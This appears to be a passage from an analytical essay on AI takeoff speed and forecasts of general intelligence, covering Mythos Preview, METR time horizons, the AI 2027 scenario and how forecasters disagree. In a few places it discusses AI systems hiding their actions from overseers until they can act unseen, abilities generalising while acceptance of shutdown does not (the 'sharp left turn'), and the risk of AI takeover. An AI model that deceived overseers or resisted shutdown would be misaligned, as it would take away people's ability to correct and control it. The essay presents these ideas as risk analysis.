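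This was very fast, but two scores eight months apart can't show a jump. The test was new, so there was no earlier trend for comparison, and its designers had chosen environments that existing models couldn't solve. Ordinary progress can also look sudden on such a test. If ability rises steadily and scores follow the S-shaped curve used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model family that starts at 1% and reaches 70% after eight months scores about 4% after two months, 13% after four and 37% after six.

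Two rival companies also reached similar scores within weeks of each other, which would be unlikely if the cause were one secret insight. They may both have trained their models on similar interactive tasks. The software around the model also mattered, since Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a sudden jump, because there were trends to compare it with. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published that June, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the model was about five months ahead of trend.

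The time horizon gives little evidence of whether Mythos Preview was a sudden jump. METR estimated an early version's time horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its old tasks could reliably measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours two months earlier, and the trend of one doubling every 131 days would have raised that to between 16 and 17 hours. The 16-hour minimum is therefore what one would expect without a jump, but the true figure could be much higher.

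A larger training run could explain a lead of five to seven months. Judging by its price, Mythos Preview was about five times the size of its predecessor. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, the run took about five times the compute. Effective compute usually grows 12.5-fold a year, so a fivefold increase equals 7.6 months of progress. The estimate is crude, because prices are only a rough guide to size and Anthropic may also have used more data.

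Opus 4.7 supports the same explanation. It came out soon after Mythos Preview, cost less to use and was back near the trend. An insight that improved every model should have lifted Opus 4.7 above the trend too, unless it came too late to use. Mythos Preview looks more like the *Great Eastern* than the atomic bomb, because a company decided to build something unusually large. The comparison is imperfect, since later models soon matched Mythos Preview.

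### What people could observe and do

Even this modest jump gave defenders less time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If hacking ability had followed its trend, defenders would have had about seven more months before any model was that good at exploiting flaws.

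Testing takes time too. Once METR has built the tasks and timed people on them, it needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. In a takeoff that lasts several years, testers could examine dozens of models. In one that lasts six months, they might manage a few rounds of testing, most of them probably with outdated tasks. In Bostrom's fast takeoff of minutes to days, they couldn't finish a single measurement.

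A gradual takeoff should also produce warnings, because weaker systems will try harmful things and fail. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argues that developers could then correct their safety methods before AI became much more powerful, and that governments would have time to coordinate. Yudkowsky doubts that warnings would be so plain, because an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide the rest. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if its abilities improved smoothly. He also doubts that people would respond well to a clear warning, since in his view rich countries didn't build enough vaccine factories even though Covid came in fairly predictable waves.

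The most important disagreement is whether safety lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Soares imagines a company that trains AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions, avoid damage and accept being switched off. Every test goes well until a system makes what he calls the sharp left turn, when its abilities carry over to the real world but its acceptance of shutdown doesn't. He expects this because almost any task rewards accurate thinking, so many kinds of training push an AI towards the same general abilities. He sees no comparable force pushing its goals towards what its developers want. Evolution similarly selected people for having descendants, but people who understand this still use contraception.

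*Sharp Left Turn discourse* presents the opposing view that developers learn from each generation of models and can add whatever they find missing to the next one's training. This works only if no single step is too large, and a critic quoted there replies that the absence of a sharp turn so far doesn't show there will never be one. If safety training works on one model, that is decent evidence that it will work on a slightly stronger successor. The evidence is much weaker if the successor is a year ahead of trend, and it might be of very little use for the kind of system Soares describes.

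Speed also determines how far one developer could pull ahead. Suppose a company stays three months ahead of its nearest rival. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its models can do tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. If they double every month, the tasks are 8 times as long, and if they double every week, about 8,000 times. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a project seven days ahead gains enough power in that week to shut down its competitors.

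In Hanson's scenario, shared improvements would keep the gap between competitors small. The public record in late 2026 looked more like this. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's index, less than two months of progress at the recent rate. But public scores cover only released models. A company that stopped publishing its methods and kept its best model for its own research could build a much longer lead before outsiders could measure it.

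## How soon do forecasters expect general intelligence, and how good have their forecasts been?

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The estimate had changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

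### Forecasts from 2023

The date depended heavily on the question's wording. Grace's team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents who were asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of what is hard to automate. The wording changed the answer five times as much as that year's progress did. The 13-year shift is more informative than either date, since both surveys asked the question in the same way.

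Some of the survey's shorter forecasts are already testable. The researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model without help. Agents that can do a week of software work have presumably passed both tests early. The forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. The researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, but mathematicians and AI together proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, after three. A strict judge might not count a joint proof, but the forecast still looks far too slow.

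On Metaculus, a site where anyone can post and revise predictions, the median date for a "general AI system" also moved earlier, from around 2040 at the end of 2022 to the early 2030s by the middle of 2023. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car, which takes some skill with robotics.

Formal models gave later dates. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much training compute human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and even 2043 now seems late.

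### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published and revised its dates more often than almost anyone else. It forecasts three milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
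| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work |

TED-AI is the closest of these to general intelligence, but it is stricter than most definitions because it requires a system to match the best people in each field rather than skilled people.

The group became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The title suggests a firmer prediction than they were making. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can easily be later than the most likely year, because AGI could arrive decades after that year but can't arrive in the past. For example, if someone gives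 AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast in the field, described faster progress than its authors expected when they published it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

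In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

### Grading the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario is detailed enough that its errors can be measured. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that actual progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

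The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts a year. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027, and end in the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would begin in August 2027. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they moved the takeoff at the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

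The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' central trajectory, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published. The two ratios differ because the original graph contained an error. Other forecasters made similar mistakes in a survey about AI in 2025. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

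The method of averaging also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they grouped related predictions and 75–84% when they counted each one separately. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's measured help to researchers was only 17% of the predicted level. That help mattered most to the scenario, because AI-assisted research causes its intelligence explosion. Much of the shortfall came from the authors' lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, so it reflects an error about early 2025 as well as slow progress afterwards.

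### Forecasts move earlier again

During 2026 the group's dates for an automated coder moved forward quickly.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main causes for the April change. METR's new tasks and newer models suggested faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. This second revision is a judgement rather than a measurement. It removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, over a third of the whole change.

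Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or even whether any would. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. If U is the speed-up today and D is the time that U − 1 takes to double, an automated coder arrives after

D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)),

where U* is the speed-up at which a company could do without human programmers. They subtract 1 because a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's central values were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Those give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

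Nobody can measure the formula's inputs well. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date moves to spring 2029. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, it moves to spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys imply after a correction for one unusually strong model, brings the date forward to November 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the uncertain values in all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that he and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing but may still have favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland pushed his own forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data.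 He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, which predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, while he said 2030. By August 2026 he thought his later date had been the better one.

Their intervals were also very wide. Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070.

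### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group revised its dates again. All six authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI development. In August, Lifland had thought there was about a 50% chance that even an automated coder, which is no harder to build than a superhuman researcher, would take until 2030.

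In a conversation published later that month, Kokotajlo, usually the boldest of the authors, said that full automation of AI research in 2027 was only slightly more likely than not, so "expected" shouldn't be taken to mean "nearly certain".

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
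| Extend the rising share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

In the last method, the group runs its full model many times with different assumptions, keeps only the runs in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, and sees when those runs reach the milestone. The 1.7 figure comes from METR's assessment, including its guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because runs that fit both figures typically have slower growth than runs that fit only the November figure.

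The filtered model gives the earliest date and depends most on METR's guess. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so either the model or METR's guess could be wrong. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a figure this high if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 20% chance if it was lower. Starting from 4%, the chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7 would rise only to 14%, but filtering the simulations treats it as 100%. The group now believes that the August model had real faults, which would make the 4% less reliable, and tried to identify them without reaching a firm answer.

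The straight-line extrapolation depends less on METR's results because it uses the faster recent pace regardless of what caused it. If the ten months from November 2026 to September 2027 are based on models improving 1.9 times as fast as before, METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would stretch them to about 14 months, ending in January 2028. At the old pace they would take 19 months and end in mid-2028. A smaller speed-up would move the forecast date back by months rather than decades, as long as the group is right about how far AI still has to go.

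That distance is harder to check than the pace. In the middle case of the filtered model, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. In early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at choosing experiments, but the tasks had checkable answers. If AI judgement is further behind on problems without such answers, all the dates in the table could be too early.

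Most of the methods also rely on data from a single company. Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge that the 1.7 figure has much less public evidence to support it than the faster rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026).

When the group reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, it reached a 1.7-fold speed-up only around April 2027, which is why they claim that reality is now five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, in August, the same group had put reality at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. These comparisons don't show that AI overtook the scenario in three months, because the August one averaged many quantities, including revenue and computing power, while the November one concerns a single quantity that nobody has measured directly.

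### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026), he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers are getting more done has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. He calculates that twice the usual experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

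He also finds the labour uplift needed to explain METR's result implausible. His own earlier attempt to explain it required each researcher to work about seven times as fast. He treats that as equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers, because adding people helps less than making the same people faster. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its research staff to losing its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of headcount, which implies that each works only about 1.3 times as fast.

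The survey probably understates the true uplift, as Tadepalli accepts, because OpenAI asked people what they would give up to use its best models instead of GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Their answers therefore leave out whatever GPT-5.2 had contributed. But the argument still gives a good reason to doubt a sevenfold uplift. It also uses people's choices between things they value, which may be more reliable than their estimates of a multiple.

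His other evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped considering it a leader because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models for research. Google's newest models have since closed much of the public gap. If AI-driven research were already determining which company leads, a company with weaker research models should have found it very difficult to close that gap.

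### Other forecasts in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in his debate with Yudkowsky, now expects one that could begin very soon. In a podcast interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development doesn't slow. He uses "superintelligence" to mean systems so much better than people at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within that year closer to 10% than 1%.

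Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was influenced by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and by METR's findings. This is consistent with his older view, since a takeoff can be continuous and still take only months.

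The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, has changed his view more. For a year and a half he argued that AI would struggle to replace workers because it can't learn on the job, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects superintelligence this soon because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On this view, AI that is very good at the narrow job of improving AI could compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.

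The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between Patel and the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people who changed their forecasts because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same trend.

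Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a much later median date for full automation, 2040, which he gives in a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He puts the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10–20% there, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil still expects progress in the meantime. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

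Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a date for AGI would tell us little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because firms had to redesign how they worked. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, and they expect people to remain in control. The autumn's mathematical proofs don't refute this view, because proving a theorem doesn't require companies to change how they work. The AI companies' revenue is a better test, and it has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. But revenue from programmers and office workers could keep growing quickly while hospitals and courts change slowly.

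### What the forecasters disagree about

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027 | about 33% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |
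| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. Erdil's 2040 forecast is for full automation, which is a much broader milestone than the superintelligence that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance within a year, especially if automation includes physical work. When Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo about the same event, AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. They still disagreed, but both thought that either figure was high enough to need a serious plan.

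The argument over pace is mostly about 2026. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project agree that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but disagree about how much of the speedup was caused by AI. More data could narrow the disagreement within a year or so, particularly if companies published how much computing power they use for experiments.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI has automated AI research. Kokotajlo expects other weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn, to disappear quickly once research speeds up. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about this step, and that a lack of data from other fields could slow it. Patel answers that gathering better data is part of an AI researcher's job. In a study he funded of public training data from 2019 to 2026, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining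 than better model designs did, and most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating new examples. Neither task requires expertise in medicine or law, but the study covered only pretraining, so it provides little evidence about skills that people learn through years of practice.

This step alone can account for most of the difference between two forecasts. Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. If one thinks it would then have a 75% chance of leading to TED-AI before the year ends, the combined chance is 45%, well inside the AI Futures Project's range. If the other thinks that chance is 20%, the combined chance is 12%. Their forecasts for general intelligence would differ almost fourfold even if they agreed about all AI progress so far.
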